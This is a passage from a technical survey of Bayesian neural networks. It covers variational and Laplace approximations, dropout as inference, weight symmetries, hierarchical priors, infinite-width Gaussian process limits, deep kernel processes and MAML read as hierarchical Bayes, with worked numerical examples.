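Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and trains the means and standard deviations by maximising the same kind of lower bound as a variational autoencoder. Chang describes the standard algorithm, Bayes by Backprop:

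1. Draw a standard normal number ε for each weight and set w = μ + σε, with σ = log(1+e^ρ) to keep it positive.
2. Run the network with these weights and compute log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D|w), where q is the approximation.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradients for μ and ρ, take a step downhill and repeat.

This takes little more computation per step than ordinary training, but it needs two numbers per weight and discards all correlations between weights. In the two-weight model, the best independent Gaussians have standard deviations of 0.30 instead of the correct 0.72. For a new input of (1, 1), like the training example, the approximation gives the prediction a standard deviation of 0.43, when the correct value is 0.31. For an input of (1, −1), about which the training example is uninformative, it also gives 0.43, when the correct value is 1.41. Chang reports that mean-field inference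 in networks can similarly be far too confident in the gaps between groups of observations.

Storing every correlation between weights isn't feasible, since a single 1,000×1,000 weight matrix has about 500 billion pairs. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the matrix as a product of two thin matrices and put independent Gaussians on their entries, so weights computed from the same entries are correlated. With an inner dimension of 15, the approximation needs 60,000 parameters, compared with 2 million for mean-field inference. However, it can represent only weight matrices of rank 15 or less.

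The Laplace approximation finds the MAP estimate by ordinary training, then approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centered there, whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior. For the two-weight model it is exact, because that posterior is Gaussian. For a network, it describes the posterior only near one peak. The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so researchers simplify it, for example by keeping only the diagonal or treating only the last layer as random. MacKay used the approximation to calculate the marginal likelihood. In Amirkhanian and Huber's tests on unscaled data with rectified linear units, the approximation diverged about 90% of the time on most datasets, so they switched to tanh.

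### Dropout as inference, and the objections

Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that dropout is a form of variational inference. Their method leaves dropout on when the network makes predictions, runs it many times and treats the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Each run drops a random set of units, and they interpret the resulting network as a draw from an approximate posterior in which the weights leaving a unit either keep their trained values or are all zero. Training with dropout and weight decay then approximately maximises the variational bound. The method adds no computation to training, which helps to explain its popularity.

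One objection to treating dropout as approximate Bayesian inference is that the spread of its predictions may not depend on the amount of data. Suppose a network has one weight, the true slope is 2 and the dropout rate is 20%. Training to minimise the expected squared error gives a slope of 2 in the 80% of forward passes that keep the weight and 0 in the rest. The average slope is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, whether there are ten training examples or ten million. The true posterior would concentrate around 2 as the data grew. Larger networks can reduce the spread by having many units contribute to each prediction, but the dropout rate still limits which distributions the approximation can represent.

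Dropout's approximate posterior also puts all its probability on isolated values, each of which has zero probability under a Gaussian prior. The KL divergence between the two is therefore infinite, and the bound is undefined unless one smooths the approximation. A related method, variational dropout, multiplies the weights by Gaussian noise and can learn how much noise to use. Arnstad and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Hron and co-authors that the prior this method implies does not integrate to a finite value, which causes problems in the posterior that cannot be fixed. Dropout may still produce a useful spread of predictions, but these objections weaken the claim that the spread comes from a posterior.

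### Many settings of the weights, one function

Symmetries in the network account for part of the difficulty of the posterior, whatever the data. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The network of Arnstad and colleagues has 16 tanh units in its hidden layer, so each setting of the weights has 16! × 2^16, or about 1.4×10^18, equivalent copies. If the prior treats the units alike, every copy has the same posterior probability.

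Four thousand draws can't visit all these copies, but a sampler that explores one copy thoroughly still gets the right average predictions. Summaries of the weights are less reliable. A unit that computes a tanh(wx) gives the same function with a = 1 and w = 2 as with a = −1 and w = −2, but averaging the two settings gives a = 0 and w = 0, which produces a flat line. Arnstad and colleagues test a pruning method that averages the absolute value of each weight over all draws and then deletes the same weights from every draw. Using absolute values avoids the sign problem, but the method still assumes that each unit has the same role in every draw.

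Rectified linear units have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, so the likelihood is constant along a curved ridge. A standard normal prior varies along this ridge, giving incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1 about 10^21 times the density of 10 and 0.1. With a completely flat prior, the posterior would be constant along the endless ridge and its integral would be infinite. Symmetry also affects the design of hierarchical models. Mouallem Rosa and Arbel avoid batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each filter's output, because it would cancel the scales that their prior controls.

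Other peaks correspond to different functions, and these do matter for prediction. Habscheid and Glaubitz point out that Laplace and mean-field methods capture only one peak. Moving between peaks is not necessarily harder in larger networks. *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (Hron, Novak and colleagues, 2022) presents a change of variables under which a sampler mixes faster as the network gets wider. A contributor to the forum thread *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* suggests that small networks may have posteriors that are harder to explore, though each gradient takes more computation in large ones.

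### What hierarchical priors changed in experiments

Arnstad and colleagues tested their priors on a standard artificial regression problem with ten inputs, only five of which affect the outcome, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the typical prediction error for independent inputs.

| Prior on the weights | 100 examples | 200 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
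| Regularised horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| Dirichlet, half-Cauchy unit scales | 2.36 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dirichlet, lighter-tailed unit scales | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.11 |

The hierarchical priors helped most when data were scarce, as one would expect of priors that suit the problem. On a dataset about the age of abalone, the networks performed almost equally well with the full training set, but some could be pruned much further than others. With the Dirichlet prior and half-Cauchy scales, the error stayed nearly constant until about 90% of the weights were removed, whereas with the Gaussian and horseshoe priors it began to rise at 40–50%. Replacing the shared budget with independent random shares gave almost identical predictions, so competition between weights seems to matter more for pruning than for accuracy.

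Mouallem Rosa and Arbel put a horseshoe prior on the filters of convolutional networks to learn from the data how many filters to keep, and fitted the model by mean-field inference. On CIFAR-10, starting from 3,072 filters, the regularised horseshoe kept 3,072, 2,643 and 205 at scale cut-offs of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. They then almost removed the KL penalty on the filter scales, so that the distributions of these scales shrank nearly to single values while the weights stayed random. This version kept 711, 209 and 207 filters at the same cut-offs. When it started from 768 and 1,536 filters, it kept 202 and 205 at the middle cut-off. The number of filters to keep was much clearer when the method optimised one level of the hierarchy instead of inferring it, which moves the method back towards empirical Bayes.

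The pruned network classified 87.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network and 78.5% for a Bayesian network with a Gaussian prior, both with all 3,072 filters. Increasing the number of filters from 768 to 3,072 lowered the Gaussian network's accuracy from 81.6% to 78.5% but raised the ordinary network's. The Bayesian networks trained for 4,000 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 500. Training gave the KL penalty at most half its proper weight, so the results do not come from a faithful approximation to the stated model.

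Habscheid and Glaubitz tested how well their hierarchical prior recovered a step-shaped signal from 50 noisy points, averaging the results of 50 MAP training runs from different starting weights. The relative error was 11.1% when the starting weights came from the prior and 19.2% with a standard starting scheme. With a Gaussian prior, the errors were 12.4% and 12.8%, respectively. An exact posterior does not depend on where the calculation begins, so the gap between 11.1% and 19.2% comes from the approximation. On a blurred signal, the hierarchical prior beat the Gaussian by a wider margin, 14.8% against 19.7%.

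The evidence from Amirkhanian and Huber is weaker. They give the mean and variance of each weight their own distributions, so the weights follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, and they use formulas to update the approximate posterior in a single pass through the data. The method's average error over their six datasets was 7.23, compared with 5.80 for TAGI, a similar method with Gaussian weights. Rescaling or shifting the test inputs changed its error by an average of 65%, compared with more than 9,000% for TAGI. But the Laplace approximation, without a hierarchical prior, had about the same average error, 7.26, and its error changed by only 27%.

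### Do priors on weights mean anything?

In late 2019, the machine-learning researcher Carles Gelada asserted on Twitter that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Wilson wrote a defence of them, and Gelada and Buckman replied in *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks* that most responses had missed the point. They agree that it is valuable to estimate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, but doubt that an arbitrary prior over weights can provide such estimates.

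Suppose that networks A and B fit every training image equally well, but A also classifies new images correctly and B doesn't. Their likelihoods are equal and cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

p(A|D) / p(B|D) = p(A) / p(B)

Networks like B exist because large networks can fit even random labels. The posterior gives A more probability than B only if the prior already did, and nobody chooses a standard normal distribution for the weights based on how the resulting networks classify new images. If the prior gives both kinds of network similar probability, the posterior averages good networks with bad ones.

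Wilson replies that the prior that matters is the one over functions. Even with vague priors on its weights, a convolutional network's architecture makes strong assumptions, such as processing every part of an image with the same filters. He adds that a vague prior often accurately describes what we believe about individual weights, and that the usual alternative is to ignore the uncertainty.

This reply shows that a vague prior over weights need not be a vague prior over functions. It does not show that A is more probable than B, since the same architecture can produce both. Wilson takes the success of ordinary training as a sign that the architecture favours good functions, but the optimiser also influences which solution training finds.

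Wilson also argues that under a vague prior the averaging takes place in function space and does not depend on how one parametrises the network. That is true only if the prior is converted correctly along with the parameters, because a prior that is flat in one parametrisation is not flat in another. For example, a flat prior on an unknown probability between 0 and 1 gives a 10% chance of a value above 0.9, while a prior that is flat in the log odds between −5 and 5 gives a 28% chance.

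Hierarchical priors partly answer the objection, because some of their settings have a meaning outside the network. Arnstad and colleagues set the typical size of the layer scale with a formula based on a guess at how many inputs matter. With ten inputs, 100 examples and a noise standard deviation of 1, a guess of four gives 0.067 and a guess of one gives 0.011. A biologist could estimate how many inputs matter, and data could prove the estimate wrong. In the model of Habscheid and Glaubitz, the scale of the first layer sets how sharp the edges are. Such interpretations exist mainly for the inputs and the first layer, and it is hard to see what expert knowledge about the variance of weights in the seventh layer would be.

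Chang observes that the details of a weight prior can have a relatively minor effect on predictions, and the table's results for 500 examples are consistent with this. With 100 examples, though, the best hierarchical prior cut the error by more than a quarter. That network had 193 weights and biases. In networks with millions of weights, the data leave far more weights undetermined, so the prior matters much more.

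## Wide layers and deep Gaussian processes

In a Bayesian neural network with fixed prior variances, the weights form a single level of unknowns, but the hidden units form one level per layer. Averaging over the weights that enter a layer gives a distribution for that layer's values that depends only on the layer below. This description is exact for networks of any size and is the most literal hierarchy in a deep network. However, the randomness at each level shrinks as the layers get wider, and the hierarchy disappears at infinite width.

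### Each layer as a Gaussian process

Write hj(x) for the output of unit j in some layer when the network's input is x. A unit in the next layer computes, before its activation function,

f(x) = b + Σj wj hj(x)

The prior gives the bias b a variance of σb² and each weight a variance of σw²/N, where N is the number of units in the layer below. Suppose we know all the values hj(x). Then f(x) is a sum of independent Gaussian variables multiplied by known numbers, so it is Gaussian too, and its values at several inputs are jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process. Its mean and its kernel, the covariance of the function's values at two inputs, describe it completely. Here the mean is zero and the kernel is

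K(x,x') = σb² + (σw²/N) Σj hj(x) hj(x')

Suppose the layer below has two units, which output 2 and 0 for input x, and 1 and 3 for input x'. With σw² = 1 and no bias, K(x,x) is (4+0)/2 = 2, K(x',x') is (1+9)/2 = 5 and K(x,x') is (2+0)/2 = 1. Given these outputs, the units in the next layer are independent draws, each with variance 2 at x, variance 5 at x' and a correlation of 0.32 between the two. Different weights in the lower layers would give different outputs and therefore a different kernel.

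For a fixed set of inputs, the kernel is a matrix with one row and one column per input. The inputs themselves give the first kernel, which sets the distribution of the first layer. The random outputs of that layer give the next kernel, and so on up to the output y:

K0 → K1 → … → KL → y

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) and *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (Hanin and Jiang, 2026) both start from this chain. The means in the chain are always zero, and each layer influences the next by setting its variances and covariances, whereas Mohamed described deep networks as hierarchies of means.

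When a kernel is random, training data can change its probability distribution. Suppose a function's values at two inputs have a correlation of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal prior probability. The function has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1. If both training targets are 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the high correlation from 50% to 71%. If the targets are 1 and −1, it falls to 3%. The targets have changed the model's estimate of how similar the two inputs are. Researchers call such changes in a network's internal representation feature learning.

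### The infinite-width limit

In the mid-1990s, Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the layer widens. The kernel is an average over N independent units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expected value. For rectified linear units with σw² = 2 and an input whose kernel value in the layer below is 1, the next kernel value has mean 1 and standard deviation √(5/N), which is 0.71 for 10 units, 0.22 for 100 and 0.02 for 10,000. Once the kernel is effectively constant, the output is Gaussian even without conditioning on the hidden layer.

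The same result follows from the central limit theorem, because the output is a sum of N independent terms. The weight variance must shrink as 1/N to keep the output variance from growing with each extra unit. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (de Araújo and Gonçalves, 2026) proves the one-layer limit for independent weights with mean zero and finite variance, provided that the hidden units' outputs have a finite mean square. The weights need not be Gaussian, but the proof doesn't cover the Cauchy weights of the previous section, whose variance is infinite.

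*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri et al., 2017) extends the argument to deeper networks by making the first layer infinitely wide, then the second, and so on. Each layer then receives inputs that already follow a Gaussian process. In a real network, every layer has finite width, so the second layer's inputs are only approximately Gaussian, and the error could affect the limit.

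*Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves that a random deep network converges to a Gaussian process as its hidden layers widen, even if they widen together and at different rates. The theorem holds for any fixed number of layers. It assumes independent Gaussian weights and an activation function that grows no faster than linearly, which includes sigmoid and rectified linear units but not an exponential. It covers the function's values only on a countable set of inputs, so it does not establish whether the limiting functions are continuous.

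*Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) extends the limit to architectures that reuse weights, such as convolutional networks. *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021) proves it without the central limit theorem, for any model whose output is Gaussian given the layer below.

### From one kernel to the next

In the limit, each kernel is a fixed function of the one before:

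Kl(x,x') = σb² + σw² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

Here φ is the activation function, and u and v are jointly Gaussian with the variances and covariance that the previous kernel gives for x and x'. For rectified linear units, the expectation has an exact formula. If u and v have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, it is

(σ²/2π) [√(1−ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]

When ρ = 1, this equals σ²/2. Without biases, dividing by σ²/2 therefore gives the correlation in the next layer:

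ρ' = [√(1−ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π

Two inputs at right angles have ρ = 0, and their correlation after the first layer is 1/π, or 0.318. For the second layer, the square root is 0.948 and the other term is 0.318×1.895 = 0.603, so the correlation is 1.551/π, or 0.494. After the third layer it is 0.605. The correlation rises because a rectified linear unit never outputs a negative number, so even two independent outputs have a positive average product.

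Continuing the recursion gives 0.87 after ten layers and about 0.99 after fifty. Very deep kernels of this kind are degenerate because they make any two inputs nearly identical. Matthews and colleagues note that Cho and Saul published the correct recursion in 2009 but derived it by an incorrect argument.

### Exact predictions without sampling weights

A fixed kernel reduces Bayesian inference for an infinitely wide network to matrix algebra. Let K be the kernel matrix of the training inputs, k the row of kernel values between a new input x* and the training inputs, t the training targets and σ² the noise variance. The prediction is Gaussian with

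mean = k (K + σ²I)⁻¹ t
variance = K(x*,x*) − k (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose there is one training example with target 1, all inputs have kernel value 1 with themselves, and the noise variance is 0.1. A new input with a correlation of 0.605 gets a mean of 0.605/1.1 = 0.55 and a variance of 1 − 0.605²/1.1 = 0.67. At the training input itself, the mean is 1/1.1, which is the partial-pooling weight τ²/(τ²+σ²) with τ² = 1. Gaussian process regression pools information between inputs according to their correlation.

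Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with those of fully connected networks trained by gradient descent on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best kernel was consistently competitive with the trained networks and often more accurate. As the trained networks got wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process.

Matthews and colleagues instead compared the Gaussian process with finite Bayesian networks, using long sampling runs to approximate the exact posterior, and found close agreement on five of six datasets. They conclude that some published experiments on Bayesian deep learning would have given very similar results with a Gaussian process, and recommend that researchers make this comparison routinely. Sampling takes so much computation that they tested only small networks and datasets. Exact inference with a Gaussian process also becomes slow on large datasets, because its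 running time grows with the cube of the number of examples.

### What a fixed kernel loses

The targets t appear in the formula for the mean but not in the kernel or the variance. An infinitely wide network therefore uses the same similarity between two photographs whether the training labels are car or plane, or day or night. In the earlier example with two possible correlations, the targets could shift probability from one to the other. Here only one kernel is possible, with a prior probability of 100%, so no evidence can change it. The hierarchy still has L layers, but its intermediate levels no longer contain anything unknown.

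Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, list three drawbacks of independent Gaussian weights. One is the loss of hidden features. Another is that the outputs become independent in the infinite-width limit. In a finite network, two outputs share hidden units, so data about one are informative about the other. In the limit, the shared hidden layer contributes only a fixed kernel, and the outputs are drawn separately. The third is that the weights of trained networks show dependencies and heavy tails, which this prior excludes.

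The kernel's settings, such as its depth and the variances σw² and σb², can still be adjusted. Lee and colleagues note that one could choose them by maximising the marginal likelihood, as MacKay's evidence framework does for a finite network. De Araújo and Gonçalves use a kernel that mixes the ones for tanh, sigmoid, rectified linear and leaky rectified linear units, and set the mixing proportions by MAP estimation. This kernel is the limit of a network with a block of units of each type. A handful of numbers then depends on the targets, compared with a whole kernel matrix per layer in a finite network.

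Networks lose feature learning because of how their weights scale with width, as well as because of the width itself. The mean-field parametrisation scales the weights differently, so that the output vanishes as the network grows. The hidden layers then have to change substantially to fit targets of ordinary size, even at infinite width.

### Deep Gaussian processes

Another way to keep the levels random is to use few units per layer. Andreas Damianou and Neil Lawrence introduced deep Gaussian processes in 2013. Each layer is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer's function:

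y = fL( … f2(f1(x))) + noise

In a neural network, each layer is a random linear map followed by a fixed activation function. A deep Gaussian process replaces both with a random function that can itself be curved, so even a layer with one output can have a complicated shape. Each layer is Gaussian given the layer below, but the whole composition is not. Matthews and colleagues explain that the central limit theorem doesn't apply because the intermediate layers are narrow. *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* shows that deep Gaussian processes also become Gaussian when their layers are wide.

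In 2014, David Duvenaud and colleagues described a problem with deep Gaussian processes. By the chain rule, the slope of a composition is the product of the slopes of its layers. With one output per layer and normally distributed slopes, this product behaves like the product of ten weights in the previous section, so a draw from a deep prior is nearly flat almost everywhere, with occasional abrupt changes. If one layer maps two inputs to the same value, no later layer can separate them. Duvenaud and colleagues proposed feeding the original input into every layer so that later layers could recover the lost information.

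Chen, Zhong and Ma (2026), in *Wahkon*, build a related model in which every connection between two units has its own one-variable function with a Gaussian process prior. Each unit adds up the functions on its incoming connections. In 1,000 simulated draws from the prior of a five-layer version, the first layer was approximately Gaussian, while the deeper layers were clearly not Gaussian and had many values close to zero.

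They also prove that an ordinary training procedure finds the most probable functions under this hierarchical prior. The procedure minimises the squared error plus a penalty λl on the roughness and size of the functions in layer l. It returns the MAP estimate when the prior variance of that layer is

τl = σ²/(nλl)

where n is the number of examples. With a noise variance of 1, 100 examples and λl = 0.01, the prior variance is 1, and doubling the penalty halves it. This extends the link between weight decay and a Gaussian prior from weights to functions, and again the fit comes without any estimate of uncertainty.

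### Random kernels without hidden units

Each layer depends on the previous one only through the previous layer's kernel, so one can leave out the hidden units and define a prior over the kernels directly. Laurence Aitchison and colleagues did this in 2021 and called the model a deep kernel process. At each layer, the model applies a fixed function to the previous kernel, such as the formula for rectified linear units, and then draws a new random matrix centred on the result.

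The natural choice for this draw is the Wishart distribution, which is the distribution of the average outer product of N Gaussian vectors with themselves. For a matrix centred on V, the variance of the entry in row i and column j is (Vij² + Vii Vjj)/N. If two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, their covariance has a standard deviation of 0.50 with N = 5 and 0.05 with N = 500. N corresponds to the width, and it is now an explicit setting for how much freedom each level has. A deep Gaussian process whose kernels depend only on distances or inner products is a special case of this model.

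Working with kernels also removes the symmetries that complicate the posterior over weights. Swapping two hidden units or flipping a unit's sign leaves the sum over units of the products hj(x) hj(x') unchanged, so equivalent settings of the weights give the same sequence of kernels.

### Weights that share a random scale

Apollonio and colleagues study a prior that keeps the kernel random even at infinite width. The weight from unit j to unit i in the next layer is √Vj times a Gaussian variable. The random variance Vj belongs to the sending unit and applies to all its outgoing weights. The kernel becomes

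K(x,x') = σb² + c Σj Vj hj(x) hj(x')

where c is the variance of the Gaussian factor. If every Vj equals 1/N, the sum is an average and settles at a constant. If instead a few units have much larger variances than the rest, those few dominate the sum at any width.

For example, let Vj equal 1 with probability 3/N and 0 otherwise. On average, three units are active, however wide the layer is. In the limit, the number of active units follows a Poisson distribution, with about a 5% chance that none are active. The kernel depends on which random units are active, so it varies from draw to draw. The limiting output is a mixture of Gaussian processes, one for each possible kernel. All the network's outputs share the same random kernel, so they remain dependent.

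An earlier theorem by others established this limit for the prior. Apollonio and colleagues identify the corresponding limit of the posterior for Gaussian noise, provided that the random kernel matrix is invertible. They prove that certain conditions on the activation function and the variances guarantee invertibility. The kernel matrix in the simple example is not invertible, because three active units without a bias give it a rank of at most 3, and there are ten training inputs. Their theorem takes the layer widths to infinity one at a time, though they also give conditions under which the order doesn't matter. They illustrate the result with numerical simulations but don't test it on real data.

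### Rare kernels and a sharper likelihood

The kernel of an ordinary wide network can deviate from its limit, but the probability of such a deviation shrinks exponentially with the width n. A fixed dataset supplies a fixed amount of evidence, which can't offset this as n grows. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, study what happens when the evidence grows in proportion to n. They use large deviations theory, which describes the probability of a rare outcome h as roughly exp(−n I(h)). The rate function I is zero for typical outcomes and larger for rarer ones.

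They divide the network's output by √n and raise the likelihood to the power n. This is equivalent to keeping ordinary Gaussian noise and multiplying the targets by √n. The posterior then concentrates on the kernel κ that minimises

I(κ) + ½ tᵀ(κ + I)⁻¹ t

where the I inside the brackets is the identity matrix and the noise variance is 1. The first term is the cost of an unusual kernel, and the second is small when the kernel explains the targets well.

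For one hidden layer of linear units and one training input, the infinite-width kernel is 1 and the penalty on a kernel value κ is I(κ) = ½(κ − 1 − log κ). With a target of 2, the total of this penalty and the data-fit term is 1.00 at κ = 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.82 at κ = 1.90. With a target of 0, the minimum is at κ = 1. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that, for networks of any fixed depth, the kernel that minimizes the total differs from the infinite-width one whenever the targets are not all zero.

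The calculations cover a network with one hidden layer and a single input variable, which learned a step function from six points. At a test input of 5, posterior samples from a network with 128 hidden units had a mean of 1.936 and a standard deviation of 0.187 with the sharpened likelihood. With the ordinary likelihood, the mean was 1.879 and the standard deviation 1.977. Papagiannouli and colleagues present this concentration as support for the theory, and the mean agrees with the predicted value. But most of the reduction in standard deviation comes from the rescaling, since dividing 1.977 by √128 gives 0.175 without any change of kernel. In this example, feature learning changes the prediction by only a few per cent.

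### Training sets that grow with the width

The infinite-width limit holds the number of examples P fixed, so it describes networks with far more units per layer than training examples. Baglioni and colleagues let P and the width N grow together at a fixed ratio α = P/N. For deep linear networks, each kernel in the chain follows a Wishart distribution exactly. As an unproven approximation, they assume that the kernels of nonlinear networks fluctuate the same way.

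For a network with a single output, the assumption reduces the whole chain to one number per layer. The effective kernel is

q1 q2 … qL × (infinite-width kernel)

Under the prior, each q has mean 1 and variance 2/N. The q's shift under the posterior to values that depend on the targets. Baglioni and colleagues point out that the result is a hierarchical Gaussian process regression in which the q's have their own prior.

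Their formula can be worked out by hand for one hidden layer and negligible noise. Let s = tᵀK⁻¹t/P, where K is the infinite-width kernel matrix. This measures the squared size of the targets relative to what the kernel predicts, and its expected value is 1 if the kernel is right. The best q solves

q² − (1−α)q − αs = 0

If s = 4, choosing q from the marginal likelihood alone would give 4, while the prior mean is 1. The solution lies in between:

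| Examples per hidden unit (α) | q when s = 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 (infinite width) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 |

This is partial pooling again, with the width setting the strength of the prior, but it pools only the overall scale of the function. Multiplying every entry of the kernel by the same number does not change which inputs are similar. Without noise, the factor cancels from the predicted mean and affects only the variance.

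Baglioni and colleagues tested the approximation by sampling the posteriors of networks with 200 units per layer and up to about ten hidden layers, on two-class image problems and synthetic data. The theory accounted for 95% to 99% of the gap between the infinite-width prediction and the sampled errors. It failed in two situations, both with many layers and 2.5 examples per unit. On synthetic data, the theory's predictions became gradually less accurate with depth. On an image task with six or more layers, the sampled error first levelled off at a value that agreed with the theory, then dropped below it. Four sampling algorithms gave consistent results.

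Other architectures retain more of the hierarchy. With several outputs, the single factor becomes a matrix that makes the outputs dependent on one another. In a convolutional network, the matrix can give more weight to some image positions than to others, which changes the mean prediction as well as the variance.

A rescaled kernel can also predict the outputs of a network that has learned features. In the mean-field parametrisation, the kernel of a four-layer network's last hidden layer developed clear blocks for the two classes of image. The theory's effective kernel had no such blocks but still predicted the test error well. Earlier work had shown that the two descriptions are equivalent for linear networks. So accurate predictions from a fixed kernel with an adjustable scale are not evidence that the hidden layers stayed the same.

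### Effective depth

The approximation above has one random scale per layer, so a deeper network has more uncertainty about its overall scale. For large N, the logarithm of the product of the q's has a prior variance of about 2L/N. The P targets provide an estimate of the same logarithm, with a variance of about 2/P. The ratio of these variances is

LP/N = layers × examples ÷ width

and the partial-pooling weight on the estimate from the data is roughly (LP/N)/(1 + LP/N). For one layer with as many examples as units, the weight is one half. Half of log 4 is log 2, which is the value of q in the table.

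Hanin and Jiang measure effective depth as LP/N, where L is the number of layers, P the number of examples and N the number of units per layer. A network with 5 layers, 10,000 units per layer and 100 examples has an effective depth of 0.05, so the fixed kernel should describe it well. With 10 layers, 200 units per layer and 1,000 examples, the effective depth is 50. Adding data can therefore make a network behave as if it were deeper.

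If depth grows along with width, the recursion for ordinary activation functions makes all inputs look alike. To avoid this, Hanin and Jiang make the activation function closer to linear as the network grows, using s φ(x/s) with s proportional to √N. With s = 10, tanh turns an input of 1 into 0.997 instead of 0.76. Each layer is then almost linear, but the small nonlinearities add up over many layers.

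For a fixed number of examples, they prove that the predictive distribution converges as width and depth go to infinity in a fixed ratio. In the limit, the kernel changes randomly and continuously with depth, following a stochastic differential equation. They then let the number of examples grow. Earlier work suggests that the order of these limits doesn't matter, but they do not prove it. In general, the limiting equation has no known closed-form solution, so they work out the predictions only to first order in LP/N. The main text contains no experiments.

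To first order, with negligible noise, the network again predicts like a kernel method with a data-dependent kernel. The mean is the same as for the fixed kernel, and the variance is multiplied by about 1 + (s−1)LP/N. With s = 4 and an effective depth LP/N of 0.05, the variance rises by about 15%. Solving the one-layer equation of Baglioni and colleagues for small α gives the same correction.

Hanin and Jiang calculate when a greater effective depth raises the marginal likelihood. To first order, a greater effective depth never lowers the marginal likelihood of a linear network. A nonlinearity adds a term that can be positive or negative. With rectified linear units and orthogonal inputs, this term is positive if the labels mostly have the same sign, and negative if they are evenly split between 1 and −1. If those inputs also have unit length and the noise is negligible, the linear term is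 zero for evenly split labels, so extra depth lowers the marginal likelihood. The labels matter because, in the recursion, each layer of rectified linear units raises the correlation between inputs, so the prior increasingly favours functions that give all of them similar values.

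## Learning across many tasks: meta-learning and in-context prediction

The networks in the last two sections each learned from one dataset, so the upper levels of their hierarchies had to come from layers or from scales shared between weights. A network that trains on many related datasets, or tasks, has an actual population of tasks to learn about, just as the coaching study had a population of schools to learn about from its eight schools. Meta-learning means learning what the tasks share.

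### A starting point as a prior mean

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, trains a network's starting weights θ so that a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick several tasks. For each one, take one or a few gradient steps from θ on a small sample of its data, which gives task-specific weights φ.
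2. Measure the loss of each φ on other examples from the same task.
3. Change θ to lower the total of these losses, by backpropagating through the gradient steps.

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, show that this procedure is a form of inference in a hierarchical model. Each task's weights come from a prior p(φ|θ), and the probability of all the data is

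p(data|θ) = Πj ∫ p(data of task j|φj) p(φj|θ) dφj

Choosing the θ that maximises this marginal likelihood is empirical Bayes. The integral is intractable for a neural network, so MAML approximates it using the single value of φ that the gradient steps reach. Because there are only a few steps, that value lies between θ and the weights that best fit the task's data, as it would under a prior centred on θ.

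In one dimension the match is easy to check. Take the school with a measured effect of 10, a shared starting point of 4 and a noise variance of 1. The loss is (10−φ)²/2, and its slope at φ = 4 is −6. A gradient step of size 0.25 moves φ up by 1.5, to 5.5. This is the partial-pooling estimate from the first section for a variance between schools of one third. For k steps of size α, a general formula that Grant and colleagues take from earlier work by Santos gives the matching prior variance as

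τ² = (1−α)^(−k) − 1

One step of size 0.25 corresponds to a prior variance of 0.33, two steps to 0.78 and four steps to 2.16. The resulting estimates are 5.5, 6.6 and 8.1, so more steps mean a weaker prior and less pooling.

The outer loop of MAML learns the centre of the prior, θ. Suppose three schools have first measurements of 10, 2 and 0, and second measurements of 8, 3 and 1. After one gradient step of size 0.25 from θ, the prediction for each school is 0.75θ plus a quarter of its first measurement. The θ that best predicts the second measurements is 4, which is also the average of each round. MAML doesn't estimate the variance between schools, because the programmer fixes it indirectly by choosing the size and number of steps. Grant and colleagues point out that a matrix of step sizes can also be learned, and it would then carry information about the prior's covariance.

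### When the equivalence is exact

The equivalence is exact for linear regression with squared error, as long as the steps are small enough not to overshoot. In the school example, a step of 1.5 would land on 13, past the measurement, and the formula would give a variance of −3.

Even in the linear case, the prior that matches MAML depends on the size of the dataset, a difficulty like the one with early stopping in the first section. MAML averages the loss over a task's examples, so a step of 0.25 moves the estimate a quarter of the way to their mean, however many examples there are. If the school's effect of 10 were the mean of 100 measurements, the step would still give 5.5. Partial pooling with a prior variance of one third would give such a precise mean far more weight, and the estimate would be 9.8. To reproduce 5.5, the prior variance would have to be 1/300. With several inputs, the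 implied prior also depends on how those inputs vary.

For nonlinear networks, the few gradient steps need not lead to the mode of any posterior specified in advance. Grant and colleagues describe the result as the mode of an implicit posterior, whose prior comes from the regularisation and early stopping. This description is so flexible that it's hard to see what result could contradict it. Using a single value of φ also leaves out the width of the posterior, so Grant and colleagues add a Laplace approximation, which improved performance on a few-shot learning benchmark.

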